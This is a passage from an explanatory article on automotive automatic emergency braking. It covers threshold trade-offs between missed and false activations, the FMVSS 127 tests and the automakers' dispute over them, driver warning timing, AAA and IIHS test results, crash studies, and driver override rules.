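| Cautious | 85 | 100 | 46% | 3,100 |
| Middle | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 2,000 |
| Sensitive | 98 | 2,000 | 5% | 2,400 |

The middle setting does the least harm overall, although 91% of its brakings are false. The 0.5% threshold applies to each braking separately, so a more sensitive setting is better only if more than 0.5% of the brakings it adds are warranted. Moving from cautious to middle adds 910 brakings, of which 10 (1.1%) are warranted, so the change is worthwhile. Moving from middle to sensitive adds another 1,003, of which 3 (0.3%) are warranted, so these extra brakings do more harm than good.

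### Reasons for a higher threshold

Manufacturers have some good reasons to set a higher threshold than the formula suggests, and at least one less good one.

The formula compares braking now with never braking, but the car can also wait a thirtieth of a second and reassess. In the street scene, the pedestrian appears 2.2 seconds before impact, and the car can still stop if it brakes 0.87 seconds before impact. Waiting during the 1.3 seconds in between does almost no harm, and the pedestrian may stop or get clear. A sensible threshold would therefore start near certainty and fall towards 0.5% as the last moment to brake approaches. Volvo's policy of intervening as late as possible has much the same effect.

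The driver may also brake, and p has to allow for this. If drivers would avoid nine in ten of the collisions the system predicts, a 5% chance that the car and the pedestrian are on course to collide corresponds to a 0.5% chance of a collision. This allowance shrinks near the last moment, because a driver who hasn't reacted by then probably won't.

Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. A score of 0.5% is accurate only if about 1 in 200 situations with that score would end in a collision, and checking this takes a lot of driving. If the true figure is 0.05%, the car will brake in situations where, by the manufacturer's valuation, it should do nothing.

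The less good reason is that a manufacturer's costs differ from society's. Phantom braking annoys customers, and some of them sue. A missed detection is easier to blame on the driver, who should have been braking anyway. If the manufacturer treats a missed detection as less than 90 times as costly as a false activation, the cautious setting in the table is its cheapest choice. In ten million encounters, that setting would add ten missed detections and avoid 900 false activations. This might be the right choice if frequent false activations led drivers to distrust the system or turn it off, but establishing that would require evidence about drivers.

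### A published algorithm with two thresholds

Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, published an emergency braking algorithm that tests the probability of a collision and its timing separately. It works as follows:

1. Compute the time-to-brake, in essence the time the car needs for an emergency stop.
2. For each pedestrian, predict a spread of possible future positions. The collision probability is the share of these that overlap the car's own future positions.
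3. If the collision probability is above 0.5, divide the time-to-brake by the time to collision. Otherwise, do nothing about this pedestrian.
4. If the result is above 0.99, brake as hard as possible.

In the street scene, the figure corresponding to time-to-brake is 0.87 seconds. When the pedestrian appears, the time to collision is 2.16 seconds, so the ratio is 0.87 ÷ 2.16, or 0.40, and the car doesn't brake however high the collision probability is. The ratio passes 0.99 once the time to collision falls to just under 0.88 seconds.

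Waiting this long makes the collision probability more reliable. Schratter and colleagues gave their simulated sensors a typical error of 0.1 metres in the pedestrian's position and 0.2 metres a second in speed. For a pedestrian walking at a steady pace, the predicted position at impact then has a typical error of about 0.44 metres when impact is 2.16 seconds away, but only 0.20 metres when it is 0.88 seconds away. By that point, it is clear whether most pedestrians will be in the car's path, so few have a collision probability near the threshold.

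This may be why a threshold as high as 0.5 is workable. In the cost formula, a threshold of 0.5 would mean that hitting a pedestrian is no worse than braking for nothing, which nobody believes. The algorithm's threshold isn't directly comparable to the formula's, because the algorithm's "probability" depends on how widely its model spreads the predicted positions. Even so, the algorithm does nothing when 40% of a pedestrian's predicted positions overlap the car's, which is hard to defend when a collision is so much worse than needless braking.

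Schratter and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation at 50 km/h, using pedestrian scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-test programme. They added two near misses, in which the pedestrian was 0.9 metres to the left or right as the car passed, and the algorithm braked in neither. Across all scenarios, it triggered 24 emergency stops but failed to prevent three collisions. It performed worst when pedestrians came out from behind an obstacle, because at 50 km/h there was too little time to stop.

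The researchers then added planning software that slowed the car earlier, wherever an obstacle might hide a pedestrian. This eliminated the collisions, left only four emergency stops, and reduced the average speed from 43.5 to 32.7 km/h. In a car with a human driver, slowing down for parked vans is the driver's job, and the emergency brake has to work at whatever speed the driver chose.

### Measuring false activations

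Simulation results are easy to misread when danger is far more common in the simulation than on the road. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), a simulated backup brake for automated vehicles responded to 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions with something crossing the vehicle's path, or 76%. It also braked in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials, or 1.1%. This means 97% of these brakings were warranted, but about a third of the trials were avoidable collisions. With the same error rates on a road where 1 encounter in 100,000 was dangerous, only about 1 braking in 1,500 would be warranted. The real figure would probably be better, since the simulated crossings were presumably harder to judge than ordinary people on a pavement.

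The system missed that quarter partly because it was designed to produce few false alarms. It has to detect danger in several consecutive sensor scans, and it depends on the vehicle's main driving system to deal first with anything that stays visible for longer. That is reasonable for a last resort, provided the main system is monitoring the road, which in a car with driver assistance is the driver's job.

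*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a paper on an entry in a self-driving simulation contest, reports results from an earlier, much more sensitive setting. The system braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but also braked in 29 of 46 runs that had no collision. Cars parked along the kerb caused most of the false activations. The software drew a rectangle around each car in the camera image, and when a parked car was at an angle to the camera, the rectangle's lower corners extended into the lane.

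The contest's scoring did not penalise collisions from behind, and a car needed to cover only 80% of the reference distance to get full marks for progress. False activations therefore had almost no effect on the score. When C_false is close to zero, so is the threshold in the formula, and a car that often brakes for no reason can score well. The developers recognised that causing rear-end collisions would be a severe hazard on a real road.

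Developers can count false activations on real roads before the software controls the brakes. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a system that ran in "shadow mode" for the first 10 million kilometres, logging every moment when it would have braked without applying the brakes. Experts then classified each event as warranted or false and had it double-checked. The resulting ratio is the real-world counterpart of the 95 to 1,000 in the invented example.

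Shadow mode also makes it easier to judge whether a collision forecast was correct, because the car's automatic braking can't have prevented the collision, though the driver's braking might have. The ratio leaves out missed detections because the experts reviewed only the moments when the software would have braked.

Without shadow mode, classifying an activation is harder. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) says that false braking remains a problem and that finding its causes requires road testing, because simulations and test tracks can't reproduce everything that happens in traffic. But on the road, the sensors may have missed something, and either the system or the driver may have changed the outcome. Test engineers therefore often rely on their own judgment to decide which activations were false.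 The paper proposes a more objective method and tries it on a simplified braking system. Until such a method is widely used, different manufacturers' false-activation rates may not be comparable.

### The pedestrian tests in FMVSS 127

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) will soon limit how high or low manufacturers can set the threshold, although it doesn't mention a threshold and, as NHTSA explained in November 2024, doesn't dictate when the brakes must come on. The standard also restricts drivers' ability to switch the braking off.

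The upper limit comes from track tests in which the car approaches a mannequin and must not touch it. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, NHTSA may choose any speed within these ranges:

| Mannequin | Car's speed (km/h) | Mannequin's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight and darkness |
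| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 | 8 | Daylight |
| Child crossing from behind two parked cars | 10–50 | 5 | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 | 0 | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult walking along the road, away from the car | 10–65 | 5 | Daylight and darkness |

In its darkness tests, NHTSA allows no more than 0.2 lux of light besides the car's own, and it tests with low beams and high beams separately. It included darkness because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to its final rule of May 2024. The other conditions are ideal, with a dry road, clean sensors and no rain or fog. NHTSA cited these conditions when it refused to let a car pass with, for example, five successful runs out of seven.

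A car whose threshold is too high will brake too late and hit the mannequin. How early it must brake depends on its speed. At 60 km/h, with the same braking as in the street scene, the car must start braking about 1.04 seconds before it would otherwise hit the mannequin. In that time, a mannequin moving at 5 km/h covers about 1.45 metres. If the mannequin is heading for the middle of a car 1.8 metres wide, it is still about half a metre outside the car's path when full braking has to begin.

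The mannequin always keeps moving, but a real pedestrian in that position might well stop. Unless the software can tell the two apart, a car that passes this test will also brake for some people who were about to stop.

Few cars performed this well when NHTSA was writing the standard. IIHS told the agency in its comments that, in its own pedestrian tests of 2023 models, 33 of 194 systems (17%) avoided the mannequin in every daytime condition and 12 of 114 (11%) did so in every nighttime condition. NHTSA relied instead on its tests of six 2023 models, in which at least one vehicle met all of the pedestrian requirements. It reasoned that the others had been built to a lower standard and that the law allows it to require better technology than most manufacturers sell.

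### The false-activation tests

Two further tests set a lower limit. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which some sensors can register as an obstacle. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. NHTSA runs both tests with and without a robot pressing the brake pedal. In each case, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g, or about 2.5 metres per second squared, to any braking from the pedal.

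The car may therefore brake gently when it has no need to. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, asked for a limit of zero because passengers notice braking at 0.25 g, and it could confuse or distract the driver. NHTSA replied that such light braking is unlikely to cause a crash and is hard to measure reliably, because wind, tyres and engine drag also slow the car.

The larger weakness is that two scenarios cover very little of what happens on a road. Neither involves a pedestrian, so a car that braked hard for everyone standing at a kerb could pass both. The tests also can't reveal rare errors. If a system brakes unnecessarily in 1 of 10,000 harmless encounters, engineers need about 30,000 such encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

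Several manufacturers and suppliers opposed the tests for related reasons, and one industry group pointed out that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific false-activation test. NHTSA accepted that the tests "establish only a baseline" but kept them, arguing that they guard against known weaknesses of earlier sensors. It expects manufacturers to deal with other false activations, and warns that a car with too many may have a safety defect. That justifies having the tests, but the lower limit on the braking threshold is still much looser than the upper one. A manufacturer worried about passing the tests that require braking would have good reason to lower its threshold.

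### The automakers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of vehicle manufacturers, made this argument when it petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the standard in 2024. It submitted a simulation of the test in which a child comes out from behind parked cars. In one version, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid contact. A human driver following the car can't react that fast, so the Alliance expected rear-end collisions whenever a system that quick braked unnecessarily.

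Toyota argued that high test speeds would force systems to act earlier, before it was clear what the driver in front intended to do. Volkswagen made the same argument about pedestrians who change course, and predicted that cars braking early for them would be hit from behind. In a fact sheet, the Alliance adds that the rule will make new cars more expensive, and calls instead for the European standard, which it says costs about a sixth as much and has similar safety results.

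NHTSA dismissed these predictions as largely speculative because no petitioner had supplied data showing that false activations would become more common. NHTSA had no such data either, and its own analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars. The agency acknowledged that dropping this assumption would reduce the estimated benefits, but thought they would probably still exceed the costs, since it had estimated them at 17 to 21 times the costs.

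Toyota and Volkswagen had asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. The agency calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead each year to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and 1 death, a loss it valued at $179.1 million. This gave it a reasonable estimate of C_miss, the harm from failing to stop, but it had almost no data on C_false or on how often false activations happen.

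Whether the automakers are right depends mainly on how fast detectors improve. With a given detector, lowering the threshold to pass the pedestrian tests will produce more false activations, however well the rest of the car is engineered. A better detector can reduce both kinds of error. NHTSA pointed to signs of rapid progress, including an IIHS test in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share that avoided it in every run rose from 10% of 2023 models to 56% of 2024 models. These figures don't count false activations, so some of the gain could have come from lower thresholds.

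The Alliance also objected to NHTSA's plan to handle false activations through its power to order recalls. It argued that punishing manufacturers for a side effect of meeting the standard was unfair, and compared the problem to early airbags, which injured people because the rules required them to inflate so forcefully. NHTSA rejected the comparison because the standard does not require any car to brake when there is no hazard. It added that manufacturers must fix unreasonable safety risks whatever their cause. A manufacturer can therefore fail the standard by setting its threshold too high and face a recall for setting it too low. That seems reasonable if there is an acceptable setting in between, but the two sides disagree about whether there is one.

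NHTSA corrected the geometry of the test with the hidden child, which was stricter than intended for very narrow cars, but otherwise left the main requirements unchanged. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the outcome "a disastrous decision by the nation's top traffic safety regulator".

### The court case and the proposed delay

In its *Petition for Review* (2025), filed on 17 January, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard but did not yet set out its arguments. Three days later, the incoming Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA (2025) moved the effective date of its November amendments from 27 January to 20 March, without changing the 2029 deadline for manufacturers.

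The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's account of the dispute (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The case was still on hold in April 2026. By then the government had told the court that it was preparing to propose changes to the standard, including giving manufacturers two more years.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers would have until September 2032. Although the announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposed rule. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

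NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024, by contrast, NHTSA considered the 2029 date practicable because cars were improving so quickly. The agency could have been honest both times, since the best cars may have met the requirements early while the rest were slow to follow, but it hasn't yet shown how many models fail or by how much.

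Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group, an alliance of insurers with consumer, medical and safety organisations, says that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB and that manufacturers still have almost three years. It also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

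The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a system can count as AEB without coming close to passing these tests, as IIHS's night-time results show. The group has a stronger argument about the harm from delay. NHTSA itself estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year, and a later deadline means more cars on the road that weren't built to meet the standard.

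NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and on the dangers of unexpected braking, which neither side could supply in 2024. A count of false activations would help, especially if manufacturers classified them the same way. But the formula also includes C_false, so the agency would have to know how hard the cars braked and how often another car was close enough behind to hit them.

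## What a warning leaves to the driver

A manufacturer worried about false activations can instead have the car sound a warning and let the driver brake. A needless chime does much less harm than a needless emergency stop. Whether a warning really leaves the decision to the driver depends on how much time the driver has.

### The timing at 50 km/h

Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a dry street with no parked cars. A pedestrian is walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s, on course to meet the middle of the front bumper. The brakes can slow the car by 9 metres per second every second, which is slightly better than in the earlier street scene and close to the limit for ordinary tyres. The car then needs this distance to stop:

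13.9² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 10.7 metres

At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in 0.77 seconds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, automatic braking has to start about 1.0 second before impact (0.77 + 0.2). A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to hear the warning, look up and press the pedal needs the warning about 2.3 seconds before impact (0.77 + 1.5).

| Who brakes | Latest start or warning (seconds before impact) | Car's distance from impact (m) | Pedestrian's distance from impact (m) |
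|---|---|---|---|
| The car, after a 0.2-second delay | 0.97 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| A driver who reacts in 1.0 second | 1.77 | 24.6 | 2.5 |
| A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds | 2.27 | 31.5 | 3.2 |
| The same driver, braking at only 4 m/s² | 3.24 | 45 | 4.5 |

If the middle of the car is 1.6 metres from the kerb, the pedestrian steps off the pavement 1.14 seconds before impact. Automatic braking can just about wait until then. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs a warning while the pedestrian is still 1.6 metres back from the kerb. If the system warns only when the pedestrian steps off, this driver's foot reaches the brake pedal about a third of a second after impact.

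The driver needs 1.3 seconds more than the machine to stop the car, even at lower speeds, because the braking distance is the same whoever applies the brakes. In that time the pedestrian walks 1.8 metres, which is often enough to take them from the pavement into the road.

### Guessing who will step off the kerb

A useful warning therefore depends on guessing what a person on the pavement intends to do. Wolf (2021), in *Early warning of pedestrians and cyclists*, describes how Volkswagen engineers tried this with an Audi A7 and a driver-assistance camera. The software tracked each pedestrian 36 times a second, extended the person's path in a straight line and compared it with the car's likely route. It issued a spoken warning, such as "Watch out for the pedestrian on the left", if the two paths would meet within 4 seconds and within 60 metres of the car.

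The camera measured sideways movement fairly well, and a third of a second of tracking was usually enough. Measuring movement towards or away from the car was much harder and took well over 0.8 seconds of tracking, which in most test drives was too long for an early warning. In ordinary streets the engineers could typically track a pedestrian for only 2 or 3 metres.

Even with better tracking, a system could not tell from a pedestrian's path alone whether they would stop at the kerb. Wolf concluded from videos that only the step off the pavement made the intention to cross certain. Head position offers an earlier clue, since people usually look at the traffic before crossing, but Wolf cites an estimate that reading it at 40 metres would take a 12-megapixel camera.

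NHTSA's standard FMVSS 127 requires warnings about vehicles ahead at speeds up to 145 km/h, but about pedestrians only up to 73 km/h. One reason NHTSA gave for the lower limit is that it is hard to tell an imminent collision from a harmless encounter with someone on the pavement.

### Why there is little room for a recommendation to brake

In the example, the system doesn't have good evidence that the pedestrian will cross until 1.14 seconds before impact, but the driver needs 2.27 seconds to comply with a recommendation to brake. To give the driver enough time, the system would have to recommend braking more than a second before it had that evidence.

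Other pedestrians are easier to predict. Somebody crossing from the far side of a two-lane road is already halfway across the other lane 2.3 seconds before impact, and somebody walking along the road may be visible for much longer. Vehicles ahead are easier still, because they are already in the lane, whereas a pedestrian may step back onto the pavement. Advising the driver makes most sense in these cases. For a person who steps off the near kerb, manufacturers rely on functions that do more than advise the driver but less than take over.

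A brake jolt is one way to try to shorten the driver's reaction time. If it cut that time from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds, the system could wait 0.3 seconds longer before warning the driver, while the pedestrian walked another 0.4 metres towards the road. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' association, and the supplier ZF cited research to NHTSA in which drivers reacted faster to a sound combined with a signal they could feel than to a sound combined with a light. NHTSA neither requires nor forbids signals that drivers can feel, but it cautioned manufacturers not to use one that drivers could confuse with lane-keeping alerts.

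Brake assist saves more time. The last two rows of the table differ only in how hard the driver brakes, and the timid driver needs the warning almost a second earlier. If brake assist turns that driver's hesitant press into full braking, a warning at 2.3 seconds is enough again.

### What FMVSS 127 requires of a warning

The eCFR text of FMVSS 127 defines a forward collision warning as a sound and a visual signal "designed to induce immediate forward crash avoidance response by the vehicle operator". The sound must pulse 6 to 12 times a second, have a pitch of at least 800 hertz and be 15 to 30 decibels louder than the average noise in the cabin. The car must mute or turn down music while the warning sounds.

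Few existing cars meet these requirements. Of six models that NHTSA tested in 2023, only a Mazda CX-90 met all the requirements for the sound, and no two models used the same visual signal. Volkswagen argued that such variety was harmless because owner's manuals explain the signals. NHTSA cited a British survey in reply, in which only 29% of motorists had read their handbook in full.

The standard's tests are based on a fairly quick driver. In some tests with a vehicle ahead, the tester brakes 1.0 ± 0.1 seconds after the warning begins, with enough force to slow the car at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). That braking alone stops a car travelling at 100 km/h in time only if the warning comes about 4.5 seconds before impact. If the warning comes later, the car has to add braking force, so these runs mainly test brake assist.

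The pedestrian tests include no braking by the driver, and they don't require the warning to come before the automatic braking. When the hazard is a vehicle, the car must give a warning and "subsequently" brake, but the requirement for pedestrians omits that word, and the test procedure allows for braking to begin before the warning. A car that sounded its warning at the moment it braked could therefore pass.

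### Information, advice or command

A manufacturer can currently describe its chime in the owner's manual as either information for the driver or a prompt to brake. That description will matter less in the United States once FMVSS 127 takes effect, because the standard will require a signal designed to make the driver respond.

The required signal gives the driver little information, because a fixed red symbol doesn't show where the pedestrian is or which way the person is walking. It is also incomplete as advice, since "crash avoidance response" could include swerving. But NHTSA plainly had braking in mind, and said it wanted the signal to "compel the driver to apply the brakes assertively". The signal is therefore meant as a command, much like a passenger shouting "Stop!"

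A warning is an odd command, because the standard does not require the driver to obey it. Whether ignoring it is negligent is a matter for liability law. But a driver can sensibly ignore a warning only after checking that it is wrong, and checking may take as long as braking. A driver who does nothing for a second and a half may have judged that a pedestrian would stop, or may still be looking for the pedestrian, in which case it is hard to call the inaction a decision. The pedal data would be the same in both cases.

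An earlier warning can serve as advice, because the driver has time to consider it and disregard it. NHTSA lets manufacturers add a milder alert of this kind before the required warning. But the system has the least information about the pedestrian's intentions at that point.

### How early real cars warn

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) provides times from real cars to compare with this arithmetic. AAA drove four models at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin that crossed from the side at 5 km/h. The test driver released the accelerator within half a second of the warning but never braked or steered. AAA did five runs in each condition, and the night runs used low beams and no street lighting. The times below are for a mannequin in ordinary clothing.

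| Car | Warning by day (s before impact) | Automatic braking by day (s) | Warning at night (s) | Automatic braking at night (s) | Collisions avoided, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 1.55–1.66 | 1.01–1.05 | 0.62–0.98; none in 2 runs | 0.53–0.90; none in 2 runs | 5 and 2 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 1.83–2.13 | 1.15–1.18 | 1.91–2.19 | 1.15–1.38 | 5 and 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1.61–1.96 | 0.85–1.06 | 0.81–1.29; none in 1 run | 0.63–0.80; none in 1 run | 5 and 1 |
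| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 2.17–2.39 | None | 2.10–2.46 | 0.31–0.46 | 3 and 4 |

At 40 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 9 m/s² needs a warning about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. In daytime, the Tesla warned that early in every run, the Camry did so in one run, and the other two cars never did. A driver who reacts in 1.0 second needs about 1.6 seconds, and nearly all the daytime warnings came about that early.

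At night, the Accord and the Malibu gave the driver almost no time to act. Every warning from the Accord came less than a second before impact, and automatic braking followed about a tenth of a second later. Even a driver who reacted in one second would have braked too late to help, so any decision to brake was left to the car.

At night, the Tesla warned the driver more than two seconds ahead and braked automatically only in the last half second, by which time releasing the accelerator had slowed it to about 30 km/h. Electric cars can slow noticeably when the driver releases the accelerator because the motor recovers energy. By day, the Tesla never braked automatically, missing the mannequin by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs and hitting it at about 26 km/h in the other two.

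AAA attributes the daytime near misses to this slowing. But at the measured 0.2 g, a car needs more than 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h, and every daytime warning came within about 27 metres of the mannequin. The car was probably still moving when the mannequin walked clear. The driver's response to the warning still mattered here, because a driver who also pressed the brake could have stopped with room to spare.

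In a town, the system would also give these early warnings for some people who were about to stop at the kerb, a drawback that testers can't observe on a test track.

### High-visibility clothing

AAA repeated the runs with the mannequin in the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers that road workers wear. The four cars avoided only one more collision in the daytime (19 of 20 instead of 18) and one more at night (13 of 20 instead of 12).

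The night total combines an improvement in one car with a decline in another. With reflective clothing, the Malibu avoided three collisions instead of one, but the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs, hitting the mannequin at full speed each time. It had responded in three runs with ordinary clothing. With so few runs, the Accord's result could be due to chance. If clothing made no difference, all three of its responses would still fall among the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve. But IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* had already raised concerns about how several automakers' systems respond to such clothing.

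Reflective clothing makes a road worker easier for a driver to see, but it doesn't help a driver who looks away and relies on the warning chime if the system can't recognise the person wearing it.

AAA also found a large improvement. In 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit the mannequin in all 16 night runs and never warned the driver or braked. The newer cars avoided 60% of the night collisions, though the Camry and the Tesla accounted for most of those avoided.

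### What crash records show

Warnings can prevent crashes, at least when the hazard is another vehicle. IIHS told NHTSA about a 2017 study of forward collision warning in cars from five manufacturers. For three of the five, cars with the warning had significantly fewer rear-end crashes than cars without it. IIHS took this as evidence that existing designs work and that the proposed rules were too prescriptive. NHTSA answered that the study hadn't examined which features of the warnings made the difference.

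IIHS estimates that cars with automatic braking have 50% fewer rear-end crashes. These cars usually also warn the driver, so the figure covers both functions. It is consistent with braking preventing many crashes that a warning alone would not, but it doesn't show how much the braking adds.

For pedestrians, the main evidence also covers warning and automatic braking together. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB among models that offered it as an option. One comparison used pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. The other used pedestrian crashes relative to a type of crash that the system couldn't affect, which helps correct for differences in how much and how riskily people drove.

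According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer that injured someone. The system made no difference on unlit roads at night. *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), by IIHS and HLDI, its sister institute on insurance losses, puts the reduction in pedestrian crashes at 32% to 33% in daylight or under street lights.

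These figures imply that only about one pedestrian crash in six happened on dark, unlit roads, but more than a third of pedestrian deaths happen there, according to the petition. If the same reductions applied to fatal crashes, pedestrian AEB would prevent at most about 22% of deaths. The cars in the study are now several years old, and AAA's results suggest that some newer ones do better in the dark.

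The largest study gives a lower figure. It comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), run by the non-profit MITRE, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (MITRE, 2025) matched carmakers' equipment records with police reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. It found that cars with pedestrian AEB had 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. For rear-end crashes, the reduction from AEB rose from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models.

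The gap between 9% and 27% is large, and the studies' methods may partly explain it. PARTS counted pedestrians together with cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some of the systems may not recognise. IIHS compared buyers who paid for an option with buyers who didn't, and the two groups may drive differently in ways that its methods did not fully correct for. The PARTS study deserves at least as much weight as the IIHS study because it is large and has precise equipment data, so 27% is probably an optimistic estimate for pedestrians, cyclists and the other groups combined.

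The partnership followed up in November 2025 with *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025). According to MITRE's summary, it found up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes with AEB, and a significant reduction in the relevant injury crashes with pedestrian AEB. In these data, AEB is most effective against rear-end crashes, where the system also has the most time to warn the driver and the least need to predict what other road users will do.

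### False and early alerts

The formula sets a lower threshold for warnings than for braking, so false warnings should be more common than false braking. It treats each false warning separately, even though drivers remember the previous one.

Suppose 50 people walk towards the kerb on a collision course with the car, and one of them doesn't stop. A system that warns the driver 2.3 seconds before impact may warn about all 50, while one that brakes a second before impact can wait until most of the other 49 have slowed down. A driver who has had 49 needless warnings will sensibly look before braking at the fiftieth. If looking takes an extra half second, the warning has to come at 2.8 seconds, when the pedestrian is another 0.7 metres back. Even more people seem to be on a collision course at that point, so warning earlier to help slow drivers can add needless warnings and make drivers slower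 to respond.

The 50 people are invented, and how quickly real drivers lose trust would have to be measured. Crash records can't be used for this because they combine the effects of warnings and braking, and they don't separate drivers who trusted the system from drivers who ignored the warnings. Some drivers will probably choose the setting that warns them latest or, where the car allows it, switch the warning off.

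A correct warning can also annoy a driver who saw the pedestrian long before. Wolf suggests checking whether the driver is already slowing down, in which case the car may not need to warn. The Volkswagen engineers gave up on spoken warnings, partly because a navigation prompt could delay them, and came to favour a less urgent version of the usual collision warning sound. Ford asked NHTSA to allow a quieter warning when the car can confirm that the driver is alert. NHTSA allows several volumes, but even the quietest has to meet the minimum.

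Alerts from one system may affect how drivers respond to another. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that drivers could confuse a vibrating collision warning with lane-departure alerts, which are more frequent. A driver who has learned to ignore the steering wheel vibrating for lane departures might also ignore it when it warns of a pedestrian.

FMVSS 127 does little about this. Its false-activation tests limit only braking, so under the procedure in the eCFR, a car can sound its warning at a harmless steel plate and still pass. In its announcement proposing to delay the standard, NHTSA asks for data on false braking but doesn't mention false warnings. A manufacturer therefore has little regulatory reason to avoid warning too often. It also has a good reason to over-warn, because each warning helps it argue after a crash that the driver had a chance to brake.

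## Overriding, switching off and relying on automatic braking

If a driver misses or ignores a warning, automatic emergency braking (AEB) may brake the car. People who object to this usually complain that it takes control away from the driver. "Control" can mean acting before the system does, cancelling the braking once it has begun, switching the system off beforehand, or understanding what it will do, and AEB affects each of these differently.

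A driver can act before AEB does, but may have little time to do so. UN Regulation 152 is the AEB standard for cars in Europe and many other countries. *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), the Spanish text from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees the standard, requires a car to warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes for a vehicle ahead, unless it couldn't predict the collision that early. For a pedestrian, the warning and the braking may start together. Even 0.8 seconds is too short for a driver who takes a second to react, so in practice the drivers who act first are mostly those who saw the hazard without the car's help.

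Once automatic braking starts, the brakes work for a second or so without the driver's foot, so the driver cannot release them by lifting the foot. The driver can cancel the braking only if the manufacturer has provided another way to do it.

Switching the system off beforehand is a much less selective form of control, because a driver who does this at the start of a journey rules out automatic braking for every pedestrian on the route before seeing any of them.

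A driver's understanding of the system is the hardest kind of control for a regulator to guarantee, and the other kinds depend on it. In a Consumer Reports survey that NHTSA cites, only 48% of owners of cars with forward collision warning said they understood how it works. Some drivers complained that their car didn't stop when the dashboard displayed "BRAKE", apparently because they thought the word described what the car was doing. NHTSA recommends that manufacturers who add a word to the required symbol use "BRAKE!", so that drivers read it as an instruction.

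The symbol may not help drivers much. In a 2004 industry study, 23% of people showed high comprehension of the symbol that FMVSS 127 requires, compared with 45% for an international symbol. But the study tested the symbols as warnings about crashing into a car ahead, and NHTSA wanted one that would also cover crashes with pedestrians. Drivers can't easily learn from experience either, because many will feel automatic braking for the first time in an emergency, whereas they use the brake pedal thousands of times a year.

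### Cancelling the braking

The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft national standard, reproduces Regulation 152, which requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. The driver can do this through any positive action that "indicates that the driver is aware of the emergency situation", such as pressing the accelerator to the floor (kick-down) or using the indicator. The introduction to the regulation also mentions steering.

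The manufacturer chooses which driver actions cancel the braking and gives the list to the body that tests the car. The clause doesn't require anyone to give drivers the list, so they may not know how to cancel the braking. The owner's manual may explain it, but few drivers read the whole manual.

Article 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) also requires that the driver be able to override AEB, and lets the driver switch it off only through a sequence of actions.

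FMVSS 127 contains no such right. Its requirements, as they appear in the eCFR, don't mention cancelling automatic braking that is already under way. They forbid any control that puts AEB in a mode in which it would fail the tests. A lawyer could argue that an accelerator pedal that suspends the braking is such a control.

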